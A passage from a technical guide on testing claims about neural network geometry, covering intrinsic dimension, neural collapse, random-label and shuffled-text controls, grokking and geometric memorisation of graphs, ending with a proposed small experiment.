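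The size of a difference in estimated ID is less trustworthy than its direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true ID is 40 for the ordinary run and 80 for the control, but the estimates are 25 and 35. The control's true ID is double the ordinary run's, but its estimate is only 40% higher. The direction can also be wrong if the point clouds differ enough in shape.

### A checklist for dimension claims

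1. Name the quantity and the object. "The TwoNN estimate for the activations in the last hidden layer" is clearer than "the dimension of the representation", which could also refer to weights or to regions of input space.
2. State whether the points are training or test images and whether they come from one class or all of them. For a single class in a random-label run, say whether the grouping follows the random labels or the true ones. Measuring both training and test images is best, because a memorising network may treat them very differently.
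3. Use the same images and the same number of points for every network. Repeat the estimate on smaller subsets, or use Gride, and report the range of scales over which it is stable.
4. Test the estimator on artificial clouds of known dimension, with the same number of points and a similar spread of variance. If it gives 20 for clouds of both 25 and 40 dimensions, it can't tell them apart in the real data.
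5. Report a linear measure, such as the participation ratio, next to the ID estimate. A Gaussian cloud with the same covariance shows how much of the ID estimate depends on other structure.
6. Include the untrained network and several runs each with true and random labels. Error bars from resampling the images are no substitute for repeated training.
7. Compare the networks when they first fit their labels and again much later. At both points, report the spread within each training class relative to the distance between classes, so that readers can see whether the classes have collapsed.
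8. Limit the claim to what the comparison supports. An invented example would be: "On 2,000 test images, at the first checkpoint above 99% training accuracy, TwoNN gave 11 to 13 in five real runs and 17 to 19 in five controls. Random labels raised the estimate at this layer. We don't claim that they raised the true dimension, or that a high estimate in another network would indicate memorisation."

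## Checking claims about clusters

Images from the same class often form tight, well-separated clusters in the last hidden layer of a trained classifier. Networks also form tight clusters around random labels, so clusters alone don't show that a network has learned categories. Anyone who claims that it has needs to specify which labels define the groups and whether new images fall into them.

### Measuring neural collapse

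The extreme form of this clustering is neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). It appears when training continues after the network has classified every training image correctly. Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, lists four properties:

- **NC1:** The activations of the training images in each class shrink towards the class mean.
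- **NC2:** The class means end up equally far from their overall mean and as far apart in angle as possible. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K − 1), which gives 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten.
- **NC3:** The output weights for each class line up with its mean.
- **NC4:** The network assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean.

NC1 matters most for claims about clusters. Its usual measure has the same name:

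NC1 = trace(S_W S_B⁺) / K.

The within-class covariance, S_W, describes how activations spread around their class mean. The between-class covariance, S_B, describes how the class means spread around the overall mean. K class means differ in at most K − 1 directions, so S_B usually has no ordinary inverse. The pseudo-inverse S_B⁺ inverts S_B along the directions in which the means differ and is zero along the rest. NC1 is therefore low when each class is tight compared with the distances between classes. Doubling every activation leaves NC1 unchanged.

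The pseudo-inverse also makes NC1 ignore some of the spread within classes. If two class means differ only in the first feature, the images could spread widely along the second without raising NC1. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) uses a simpler variance ratio that counts every direction. This ratio is the average squared distance between images and their class mean, divided by the average squared distance between the class means and the overall mean. Reporting both measures makes sense.

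### Why collapse doesn't need meaningful labels

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, explain collapse with a model that leaves out the images altogether. Their unconstrained-features model treats the last-layer activations of each training image as free variables, which training can set to any values. The justification is that a large enough network can produce almost any activations it needs. Training then minimises

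average cross-entropy + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖².

W and b are the weights and biases of the output layer, H contains the activations of all the training images, and the three penalties act as weight decay.

Zhu and colleagues prove that every global minimum of this loss is fully collapsed if the classes are equally large and there are at least as many features as classes. If there are more features than classes, the loss has no other local minima where training could get stuck.

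Images with the same label end up at one point because moving them to their average lowers the total loss. Suppose two of them have a single feature each, with values 1 and 3, and both move to the average, 2. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the features, so its average over the two images can't rise. The sum of squares in the penalty falls from 1 + 9 = 10 to 4 + 4 = 8, so the total loss falls. Averaging lowers it in the same way for any images that share a label but not a position. The argument doesn't depend on what the images show, so permuting the labels changes which images share a point but not the lowest possible loss.

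Zhu and colleagues tested whether collapse depends on the input by replacing every CIFAR-10 label with a random one. They trained four-layer multilayer perceptrons and ResNet18 networks of several widths, using a learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.0001. Sufficiently large networks reached zero training error, and wider networks tended to have lower training error and stronger collapse. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the input has minimal influence on collapse.

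The experiment shows that collapse doesn't require meaningful labels. It is weaker evidence that the images hardly matter, because the random-label runs used different settings from the main runs on true labels. The true-label runs started at a learning rate of 0.05 with weight decay of 0.0005. Runs with matched settings would be needed to tell whether collapse happens as quickly and goes as far with random labels as with true ones.

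*Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed, 2022) points out that practical networks typically don't reach exact collapse, for example because deep layers can't freely rearrange the activations they receive. Random labels probably make exact collapse harder to reach than real labels do, since two nearly identical photographs may have to end up in different clusters.

The theorem's condition on class sizes also matters for controls. When classes are unbalanced, the means of the smallest classes can merge, as Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) note in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*. This is another reason to permute the existing labels, which preserves the class sizes.

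A researcher should also check that the real run collapses. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse in ResNet-50 or BERT over a standard number of training steps on four datasets. After the first few epochs, NC1 on the training data stayed roughly constant and within a factor of ten of its value on held-out data.

### The same activations under two groupings

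Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has one feature in its last hidden layer and has memorised random labels for equal numbers of cats and dogs. Images labelled "cat" have an average activation of +1 and images labelled "dog" an average of −1, with a variance of 0.01 within each label. The between-label variance is 1, so

NC1 = (0.01 / 1) / 2 = 0.005.

Now group the same activations by what the images really show, and suppose that the class means are +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs. The between-class variance is 0.1² = 0.01. The total variance is still 1.01, so the within-class variance must be 1.00, and

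NC1 = (1.00 / 0.01) / 2 = 50.

Regrouping the images raised NC1 from 0.005 by a factor of 10,000, without any change in the activations. Reporting only the 0.005 would correctly show that the network forms tight clusters, but would omit that the clusters contain nearly equal numbers of cats and dogs.

Whether 50 is high depends on the number of images. Small groups differ more by chance, which makes the between-class variance larger and NC1 lower. If we repeatedly split the activations in this example into two random groups, the median NC1 would be about 2.2 times the number of images per group. That is about 55 with 25 images per group and about 11,000 with 5,000 images per group. A score of 50 would be unremarkable in the first case, but strong evidence of a small difference between cats and dogs in the second.

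The true classes can also be well separated when the score is high. Suppose images labelled "cat" are at 1.1 if they really show cats and at 0.9 if they show dogs, while images labelled "dog" are at −0.9 if they show cats and at −1.1 if they show dogs. All the averages and variances above still hold, and NC1 for the true classes is still 50, yet cats and dogs are perfectly separated inside each cluster. The same scores could also arise if 55% of the cats happened to receive the label "cat" and the clusters had no internal structure. Computing NC1 for the true classes inside each cluster would distinguish the two cases, because it would be zero in the first and very high in the second.

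### What happens to new images

Hui and colleagues distinguish collapse on the training set from two kinds of collapse on test images. Weak test collapse means that every new image lands on one of K points, though not necessarily the right one, while strong test collapse requires each image to land on the point for its correct class. They consider the strong version unrealistic because their definition covers training sets of any size, so even a network trained on ten images would have to classify every new image correctly.

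ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks were trained on five image datasets for 80,000 steps, until the training loss was close to zero. The variance ratio on the training set usually became very small, but not for VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. The ratio on the test set did not become negligible in any experiment. A test of weak collapse for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 used k-means clustering to find the K points. The spread around these points was smaller than around the true class means, but it did not vanish.

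Clustering on training images and clustering on test images can change in opposite directions. When Hui and colleagues increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the final variance ratio fell on test images but rose on training images. They note that the rise may depend on when training stops, since they expect the training ratio to reach zero eventually, whatever the size of the training set.

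*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) cites an apparently opposite result. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) reports that collapse extends to test images and new classes. Hui and colleagues reply that this result doesn't meet their definition of collapse, which requires the variance to vanish as training continues on a fixed number of images. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how tight a cluster has to be to count as collapsed. Researchers can avoid this disagreement by reporting the measured variance for both training and test images.

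These studies trained networks on true labels, but in *Memorization-Dilation*, Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022) studied how random training labels affect the clustering of test images. They took two classes from each of four image datasets, redrew between 2.5% and 40% of the training labels at random, and trained networks with nine hidden layers for 200 epochs. They then computed NC1 on test images grouped by true class and called it dilation, because it rises as the classes spread out.

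One measure of memorisation uses the training images whose labels were redrawn at random. It sums the distance from each image's activations to the average activations of test images from its true class. A network that ignored the random labels would keep these images close to their true class and score low.

The square root of test NC1 rose roughly linearly with memorisation, except at high levels. Networks trained with cross-entropy and those trained with label smoothing (a variant that softens the target labels slightly) followed the same line, but label smoothing led to less memorisation. Networks trained with squared error followed a different line, so a given amount of memorisation doesn't always cause the same amount of dilation.

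Nguyen and colleagues attribute the relationship to the similarity of images within a class. A network tends to give similar images similar activations. To memorise random labels, it has to separate the activations of some similar images, with no general rule for which ones. New images from the same class then get scattered activations as well.

This seems plausible, but part of the straight line could come from the memorisation measure itself. The measure is a sum of distances, so it grows with the number of redrawn labels even if each image moves equally far. It also depends on the overall scale of the activations, while NC1 doesn't. An average distance divided by the distance between classes would avoid both problems.

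The results also cover only moderate noise, because redrawing 40% of the labels in a two-class set makes about 20% of them wrong. They don't show whether the straight line continues up to a fully random control. The pattern was similar but less exact with up to ten classes.

### Does collapse help generalisation?

After a network reaches 100% training accuracy, neural collapse develops and test accuracy can keep improving. In *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) propose that both happen because the margin keeps growing. An image's margin is the correct class's output score minus another class's score. Cross-entropy is still above zero when every training image is classified correctly, so training continues to widen the smallest margin. Gao and colleagues prove that, in the unconstrained-features model, this margin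 grows without limit as the loss approaches zero.

They then derive an upper bound on test error. Once training error is zero, the bound consists of terms that shrink as the margins grow. For K equally large classes, the main term is

(R / K) × Σ 1/γ,

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different classes and γ is the margin between the two. R is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of functions can fit random signs. Wider margins lower the bound, which would explain why test accuracy improves late in training.

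A random-label control is a difficult case for this account. The proof that margins grow doesn't use the images, so it should apply to random labels too. But in a ten-class control, the test error stays at 90% however wide the margins become, so any valid bound must be at least that high. If the real run has similar margins and the same architecture, its bound will be similar and can't explain its much lower error. R is also likely to be large for these networks, since they can fit random labels.

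The account could still hold despite this objection if the control had much smaller margins than the real run. Raw margins grow with the scale of the output weights, so a fair comparison would divide them by the size of the weights and activations. If these normalised margins were clearly larger in the real run, they might explain some of the difference in test error.

Experiments with true labels also suggest that collapse alone doesn't determine test accuracy. Gao and colleagues fixed the output layer in a collapsed arrangement, then trained the same network ten times, each time assigning the classes to different positions in that arrangement. All ten runs reached 100% training accuracy and almost zero loss, but their test accuracy differed significantly. Zhu and colleagues found that ResNet18 networks trained with three different optimisers all collapsed but had notably different test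 accuracy.

Han and colleagues tested whether generalisation requires collapse by penalising tight clusters during training on CIFAR-10. The network generalised as well as it did without the penalty. They also studied grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training set. A small transformer learning modular arithmetic started to form clusters while it was still memorising, before its accuracy on new examples rose.

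Theory also supports a link. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves that the gap between a class's variance on the training set and in the whole population shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training images in the class. Tight training clusters should therefore extend to new images if n is large enough. The required n depends on the network, and if the network can memorise random labels, the guaranteed limit on the gap may still be too large to be useful.

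Low NC1 on the training set isn't evidence that a network has learned the right classes. Collapse may well help a network that has already learned them, and the margin account is a reasonable explanation for small late gains. But tight clusters can also be a disadvantage. When Hui and colleagues trained networks on broad categories, such as animals and objects, and then retrained them on the original classes, the more collapsed checkpoints did worse. These checkpoints may also have differed in training time, so collapse isn't necessarily the cause.

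### True classes inside a control

A control may also form clusters that match the true classes, even though its labels contain no information about them. Images of the same class often have similar colours and shapes, and a network tends to turn similar inputs into similar activations. Early in training, the random labels do little to break up these groups.

The closest evidence comes from two experiments by Yang and colleagues. In one, they randomly split each CIFAR-10 class in two, giving 20 labels. In the other, they merged the ten classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs. In both, the last-layer activations at some point formed ten clusters that matched the original classes. The activations collapsed into 20 or five clusters only later, after training accuracy had reached 100%.

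The merged pairs still had internal structure, with airplanes and dogs forming separate groups within their shared cluster even after 1,000 epochs. Yang and colleagues used an unsupervised clustering method to divide each of the five clusters in two, then trained a linear classifier on the ten resulting groups. The classifier reached 93% accuracy on the original ten classes, close to the accuracy of the same architecture trained directly on those classes.

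Neither experiment used fully random labels. After the random split, each label still identified the original class. In the merged labels, airplanes and dogs shared one label, while cats and ships shared another. To tell the two pairs apart, the network had to distinguish airplanes from ships and dogs from cats, and the features it learned for this probably also separate airplanes from dogs. Fully random labels would not provide this indirect information.

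Ketha and Ramaswamy's probes recovered true classes from networks trained on fully random labels, though far better on MNIST than on CIFAR-100. Since probes can also do well on untrained networks, a researcher who finds true-class clusters in a control should check for the same clusters in the untrained network and in the raw pixels. If they are equally clear there, input similarity is enough to explain them.

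### Scoring clusters in three ways

The following procedure separates clusters that come from fitting the labels from clusters that reflect the true classes:

1. Choose a set of training images and an equally large set of held-out images, with the same number from each true class. Use both sets for every network.
2. At step 0 and at every later checkpoint, compute NC1 and the variance ratio three times: for the training images grouped by training label, for the same images grouped by true class, and for the held-out images grouped by true class. The first two groupings are identical in the real run. In the control, the second corresponds to the restored examples described earlier.
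3. Shuffle the group labels many times without retraining, and recompute the scores to get a chance baseline.
4. In the control, also score the true classes inside each random-label cluster.
5. Plot the scores on a logarithmic scale against training steps and training accuracy, with several real runs and several controls.

The sets need to be the same size because the chance baseline depends on the number of images. For K groups of n images, random grouping gives a variance ratio of about nK/(K − 1). On CIFAR-10, that is about 5,600 for the full training set and 1,100 for the full test set, so a random grouping would appear five times as tight on the test set.

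The held-out images in the control have no random labels from training, and giving them new ones would only reproduce the chance baseline. A researcher could instead group them by the network's predictions to see whether new images form tight clusters of any kind. Each control needs its own grouping, because memorising networks make different predictions for images outside the training set.

| Pattern | What it supports |
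|---|---|
| The training-label score falls equally far in the real run and the control | Fitting labels is enough to produce the training clusters, so they aren't evidence of learned categories |
| The training-label score falls further in the real run | True labels may make collapse easier, unless the control catches up with more training |
| The held-out score is low in the real run and close to chance in the control | The real run's clusters extend to new images and depend on the link between images and labels |
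| The held-out score is equally low in both | The clusters don't depend on true labels and may come from input similarity |
| The real run's training score falls, but its held-out score hardly changes from step 0 | Training has tightened the clusters only for the images the network trained on |
| The control's true-class score is better than chance but no better than at step 0 | Similar images already had similar activations before training |
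| The control's true-class score improves at first and then gets worse | The network groups similar images early on, and memorisation later breaks up the groups |

In the last two patterns, the score inside each random-label cluster can show whether the true classes are still separate there.

A low held-out score in the real run's last layer is partly another measure of test accuracy. Hui and colleagues point out that a network with widely scattered test activations would make noisy decisions, so lower test error almost has to come with less scatter. The held-out score is probably more useful in earlier layers, where test accuracy can't show whether the classes have already separated.

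## Controls for language models and relational tasks

A researcher can randomise an image classifier's labels without changing the images. A language model's inputs and targets can't be separated as cleanly, because the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Each token is first a target and then part of the input, so shuffling the targets changes the inputs too. Tasks that relate one item to another, such as countries to capitals, are closer to image classification because the question and the answer are separate.

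### What to randomise instead of a label

In each of these controls, a model can still fit its training data by lookup, which means storing each answer separately.

| Control | What lookup can still achieve | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings of tokens | Reciting the training strings, up to the model's capacity | Word frequencies, grammar and meaning |
| Facts with shuffled objects | Answering every question from training | Links between facts, such as neighbouring countries sharing a language |
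| An arithmetic table filled at random | Giving the stored answer for every pair of numbers from training | The rule that gives the answers for other pairs |
| A graph with rewired edges | Naming the neighbours of every node | The original routes and distances, though new ones replace them |

When the training data consists of facts, it makes sense to shuffle the objects within each relation. France is then paired with a random capital, but the answer is still a capital, and each capital appears as often as before. Shuffling across relations would also remove the link between the type of question and the type of answer.

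A control for a relational task has to change which items go together, so consistently renaming the items is not a control. If a researcher swaps the symbols 3 and 7 everywhere in an addition table, the learning problem stays the same, because the network starts with a random vector (an embedding) for each symbol. Renaming the nodes of a graph has no effect for the same reason.

A researcher can also randomise the facts in every run and vary the network instead. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trains a one-layer transformer on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with 2 to 16 relations each. Its control removes the learnable representation to show which experimental signs depend on it. This design tests how a network stores arbitrary facts, but not whether real facts would produce different geometry.

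### Training on random strings

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture on random strings of 64 tokens, with each token drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information, so a string carries 704 bits. The strings have no patterns to learn, so any bits a trained model saves in encoding a string count as memorisation. If the model assigns a string a probability of 2⁻⁴, which is equivalent to 4 bits, it has memorised the other 700.

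The number of memorised bits grew with the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. It could therefore fit a control set of 10,000 strings, but not one of 100,000.

This limit makes it hard to build a matched control for a large language model. OLMo-2 7B, one of the models Li and colleagues studied, trained on about 4 trillion tokens. If the limit of 3.6 bits per parameter holds at that size, the model could store about 25 billion bits. That is about 2.3 billion random tokens from the same small vocabulary, less than a thousandth of the number it trained on.

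The control would therefore have to train repeatedly on a much smaller dataset, and the real run would have to do the same to match it. But the real run may then memorise much of its data too. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models began to do better on new text only once the dataset exceeded their capacity. With a small dataset, both networks might be memorising, so it would help to repeat the comparison with datasets below and above the models' capacity.

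Morris and colleagues measured memorisation in bits and did not examine geometry. Uniform random strings would also be a poor geometric baseline for text, because they make every token equally common. Shuffling the tokens of a real corpus once, across all its documents, would remove the word order but keep the token frequencies.

### Showing shuffled text to a finished model

Shuffling a prompt and showing it to a trained model takes much less compute than a new training run. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) did this with four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*. For each of 2,244 prompts, they treated the 1,024 tokens as a cloud of points and estimated the cloud's intrinsic dimension (ID) at each layer.

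The ID peaked in the early to middle layers. The researchers then cut a prompt into blocks and shuffled them, with block sizes going from 256 tokens down to single tokens. In Llama 3 8B, the peak rose with the degree of shuffling, and full shuffling also raised the average over all the prompts.

Prompts with higher intrinsic dimension (ID) also tended to have higher surprisal, meaning the model gave lower probabilities to the tokens that came next. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that the two are linked through the model's output scores. They show that, in a simplified case, prediction uncertainty grows with the logarithm of the dimension.

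This experiment shows how a trained model responds to disordered text, but it can't show the effect of memorising that text, because the weights never change and the model has not learned the shuffled prompts. A model that had memorised them could easily predict each next token. If ID still followed surprisal in that model, the ID of the shuffled text would be high before the model trained on it and lower afterwards.

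Even for a trained model, the effect of shuffling depends on which points make up the cloud. Viswanathan and colleagues note that studies which take only the last token from each of many prompts find the opposite result, that shuffling lowers ID. They attribute this to different prompts being only weakly related in meaning. The last-token clouds have an ID of around 40, compared with around 10 for the tokens within one prompt.

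Other controls also leave training unchanged. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) uses the label-shuffling and untrained-network checks described earlier, and also shuffles the order of the layers. To separate the effect of the text from the effect of training, a researcher would need to train one model on ordered text and another on shuffled text, then measure both models on both kinds of text.

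### Rising dimension and n-gram memorisation

The phase study by Li and colleagues needs such a control because it links changes in dimension to different kinds of learning. Its main measure, RankMe, is the effective number of directions described earlier, but computed from the eigenvalues of the activation covariance instead of the singular values of the weights. For the cloud with eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1, RankMe is about 2.4, while the participation ratio is 2.

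Li and colleagues measured this dimension for the last-token activations of many text sequences at successive checkpoints. It collapsed while the learning rate was rising, then expanded two- to threefold, and later contracted.

They tracked memorisation by comparing the model's probabilities with those of an n-gram model, which finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also appears in the training corpus and checks what came next there. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, about 89% of the matching runs had five tokens or fewer. Agreement between the two models peaked late in the expansion and then levelled off or fell slightly. Most of the improvement in TriviaQA accuracy came during the contraction.

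However, agreement with n-gram statistics isn't necessarily memorisation, if memorisation means learning associations that are useless on new examples. Learning that "York" often follows "New" helps a model predict new text. So the expansion may partly reflect learning short, reusable patterns.

Li and colleagues used controls only in a small linear model, which had fewer features than classes and in which some classes were more common than others. The contraction disappeared when they made the classes equally common or added enough features. Replacing cross-entropy with squared error produced a steady expansion that levelled off. They did not train a language model on randomised text as a control, and they describe their findings on language models as "primarily correlational".

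The linear model suggests that unequal token frequencies and a narrow network could produce expansion followed by contraction even if the training data contained no sentences. Two controls could test this in a real language model. The first is to train it on a corpus with all its tokens shuffled, which keeps the token frequencies. The second is to train it on text generated from short n-gram statistics, which keeps local patterns but removes most long-range ones.

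If both phases appeared with the shuffled corpus, token frequencies would be enough to explain them. If the expansion appeared only when n-grams were preserved, the link to n-gram learning would be stronger. If only real text produced the contraction, that would support Li and colleagues' suggestion that it reflects longer-range learning.

### Local dimension during overfitting and grokking

Ruppik and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, applied TwoNN to small neighbourhoods of token activations and averaged the results. One of their tasks was addition modulo 197, where sums wrap around after 196. They trained a two-layer transformer on 10% to 50% of the possible sums, with five random seeds for each fraction.

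Every network soon fitted its training sums almost perfectly, and the local dimension of the training activations rose at first. In the networks that later generalised (an example of grokking), the dimension then fell at about the time accuracy on new sums started to rise. In the networks trained on 10% or 15% of the sums, accuracy on new sums stayed low and the dimension stayed mostly flat after its initial rise.

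The small training sets provide a comparison with memorising networks, but they are not a randomised control. The smallest training set had about 3,900 of the table's 38,809 sums, and the largest had about 19,400. Over 60,000 batches of 512, the network saw each sum about 7,900 times with the smallest set and 1,600 times with the largest. The flat dimension might therefore come from having fewer examples or from seeing each one more often. A randomly filled table of the same size would keep the number of examples and the number of repetitions the same.

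Ruppik and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to recognise emotions in dialogue. The mean local dimension fell from 9.94 to about 7.25 after one epoch, then rose to about 8. Validation loss also rose over those later epochs, which they take as a sign of overfitting.

But the dimension rose similarly on the training, validation and test sets, so the rise wasn't specific to the examples the model had trained on. One measure of validation performance, which gives rare emotions the same weight as common ones, also improved for about three epochs. Fine-tuning on randomly assigned emotion labels would show whether memorisation alone produces the same rise.

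### Randomised arithmetic tables

No 2026 study yet seems to train a large language model on shuffled relations and compare its geometry with that of a matched run on real relations. The closest work in small models is *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026), which trains transformers and a feed-forward network on addition modulo 113, 149 and 197. As a control, it randomly permutes the training answers but keeps the true answers in the test set. It measures topology and estimates local dimension with TwoNN on the same checkpoints.

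Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used random answers to measure the time needed for memorisation. They trained two-layer transformers on half of a table of modular division, and on an equally large set of random answers. Memorisation time was the number of epochs needed to reach 99% training accuracy. It closely followed

memorisation time ≈ 12.1 × exp(11.1 f),

where f is the information in the random answers divided by the model's estimated capacity. If the answers take up 10% of the capacity, memorisation takes about 37 epochs. At 40%, it takes about 1,000.

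Some small models generalised on the real table without delay, even though their estimated capacity was enough to memorise it. These models learned the rule faster than they memorised random answers. Larger models memorised faster and could fit the real table before they generalised. Network size therefore determines whether a real run has a memorising stage to compare with the control.

Song and Ye estimated their models' capacity at 0.785 bits per parameter, far below the 3.6 that Morris and colleagues found. They used different architectures and training settings, and their models had to predict one answer per example rather than every token in a string. Researchers should measure capacity in the network they are studying rather than rely on either figure.

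### Orderly geometry from memorised edges

Tables of arbitrary facts can also produce geometry that looks like learned structure. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained models to memorise graphs one edge at a time. Given a node, the model had to name one of its neighbours. An edge can't be inferred from the others, so the model had to memorise each one.

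They distinguish two ways to store the edges. If Φ(u) is the embedding of node u, the model's score for v as a neighbour of u has one of these simple forms:

- **Associative memory:** Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v). The node embeddings are arbitrary, and the matrix W records which pairs go together.
- **Geometric memory:** Φ(u)·Φ(v). The arrangement of the embeddings records the graph itself.

The main graph consisted of many equally long paths leading out from one root. A transformer trained only on edges placed the first and last nodes of each path closer together than nodes from different paths, although the first and last nodes had never appeared together in a training example. After further training on some of the paths, it could also predict the first step towards the end of a path left out of that training.

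A ring of six nodes illustrates how single edges can produce this kind of order. The adjacency matrix has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 elsewhere. Its largest eigenvalue is 2, and the corresponding eigenvector gives every node the same value. The next two eigenvalues are both 1, and their eigenvectors place the nodes at the corners of a regular hexagon. If the corners are at distance 1 from the centre, the dot product is 0.5 for neighbours, −0.5 for nodes two steps apart and −1 for opposite nodes. The embeddings reflect distances around the whole ring, although each training example contained only one edge.

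Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that simplified two-layer models learned embeddings along such leading eigenvectors. In transformers, they found a similar but less tidy geometry, and they suggest that transformers mix geometric memory with some lookup.

The networks could have used lookup alone, since on small graphs the same training setup could fit every edge with frozen node embeddings and one trainable layer. Lookup also formed faster, taking about 2 training steps on one small graph compared with about 100 for the geometry. The geometry still appeared without weight decay or dropout, and on sparse graphs it was not much more compact than lookup. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave open why the networks learn the geometry instead of lookup.

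Orderly embeddings in a checkpoint therefore don't show that the training facts followed a rule. Memorising the edges can still help a model answer new questions, because together they determine distances and routes. Random image labels provide much less relational structure. If each image is a node linked to its label, the graph consists of a separate star for each class, and the corresponding geometry would be a set of clusters, much like neural collapse.

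The frozen-embedding comparison changes the network but keeps the graph. Rewiring would change the graph and keep the network, but the new graph could have an orderly geometry of its own. For example, rewiring the ring into two separate triangles would leave each node with two neighbours, but the leading eigenvectors would now place the nodes in two tight clusters. Someone who saw clusters in this control might mistake them for an artefact of training, when they accurately reflect the new graph.

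Researchers should therefore compare embeddings with distances in the graph the network trained on, and separately with distances in the original graph. This resembles grouping images by their random labels and then by their true ones. Low similarity between neighbours doesn't prove lookup either. Models with separate input and output embeddings sometimes place neighbours far apart and nodes two steps apart close together, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues still count as geometric memory. They found that adding an edge from each node to itself usually removed the pattern.

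### An affordable experiment

A small map would make a good test. It could have 400 places on a 20 × 20 grid whose opposite edges join, so that every place has a neighbour to the north, south, east and west. This gives 1,600 facts, each consisting of a place, a direction and the neighbour in that direction.

The control shuffles the northern neighbours among the places and makes "south" the reverse of "north". It does the same for east and west, and redraws any link from a place to itself. Every place still appears equally often in each role, and every link still works in both directions, but going north and then east no longer leads to the same place as going east and then north.

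Both versions hold out 10% of the links in each pair of directions, along with their reverses, which leaves 1,440 training facts. A network could work out a missing link on the real map by going round the other three sides of a square. That wouldn't work on the rewired map, but the network could still narrow the options by elimination. If 40 northern links are missing, only 40 places have not appeared as a northern neighbour, so guessing among them would give 2.5% accuracy instead of 0.25%.

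A two-layer transformer with a width of 128 has roughly 600,000 parameters. By Song and Ye's formula, which comes from a different task, it would memorise the training facts in about 16 epochs. Training should continue for at least 50 times as long, because geometry took about 50 times as many steps as lookup in the small-graph example above. That is about 1.2 million presentations of short examples per run, so five real runs and five controls, each with its own rewiring, would need little compute. A few runs with frozen embeddings would show what lookup looks like on each map.

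The main measure would be the rank correlation between the similarity of two places' embeddings and the number of steps between those places, excluding direct neighbours. Shuffling the place names in the analysis gives a chance baseline. The researcher should also record accuracy on the held-out links and the participation ratio of the embeddings, and pair checkpoints by training accuracy as well as by training step.

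| Hypothesis | Prediction for the real map | Prediction for the rewired map |
|---|---|---|
| The network uses lookup | Embeddings don't follow distances, and held-out accuracy stays near chance | The same |
| Memorising links is enough to create geometry | Embeddings follow distances on the map | Embeddings follow the rewired distances, while held-out accuracy stays near chance |
| Geometry requires a regular pattern | Embeddings follow distances, and held-out accuracy rises | Embeddings follow neither the rewired nor the original distances |
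| Long training changes the dimension, whatever the links are | The participation ratio changes | It changes by a similar amount, even if the embeddings follow neither map |

The correlations should be compared with care because places on the real map can be up to 20 steps apart, while most pairs on the rewired map would be only four to six apart. With less variation in distance, the control may have a weaker correlation even if it stores its links in the same way. An arrangement computed directly from each map's leading eigenvectors would show how strong a correlation to expect.

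The participation ratio can't distinguish the second hypothesis from the third. The grid has four equally strong leading directions after the constant one, two for each way round the map, while a random rewiring has many directions of similar strength. The real run could therefore have a lower dimension just because its map is simpler, even if both networks memorise their links in the same way. Checking whether the control's embeddings follow the distances on its own rewired map is more informative.
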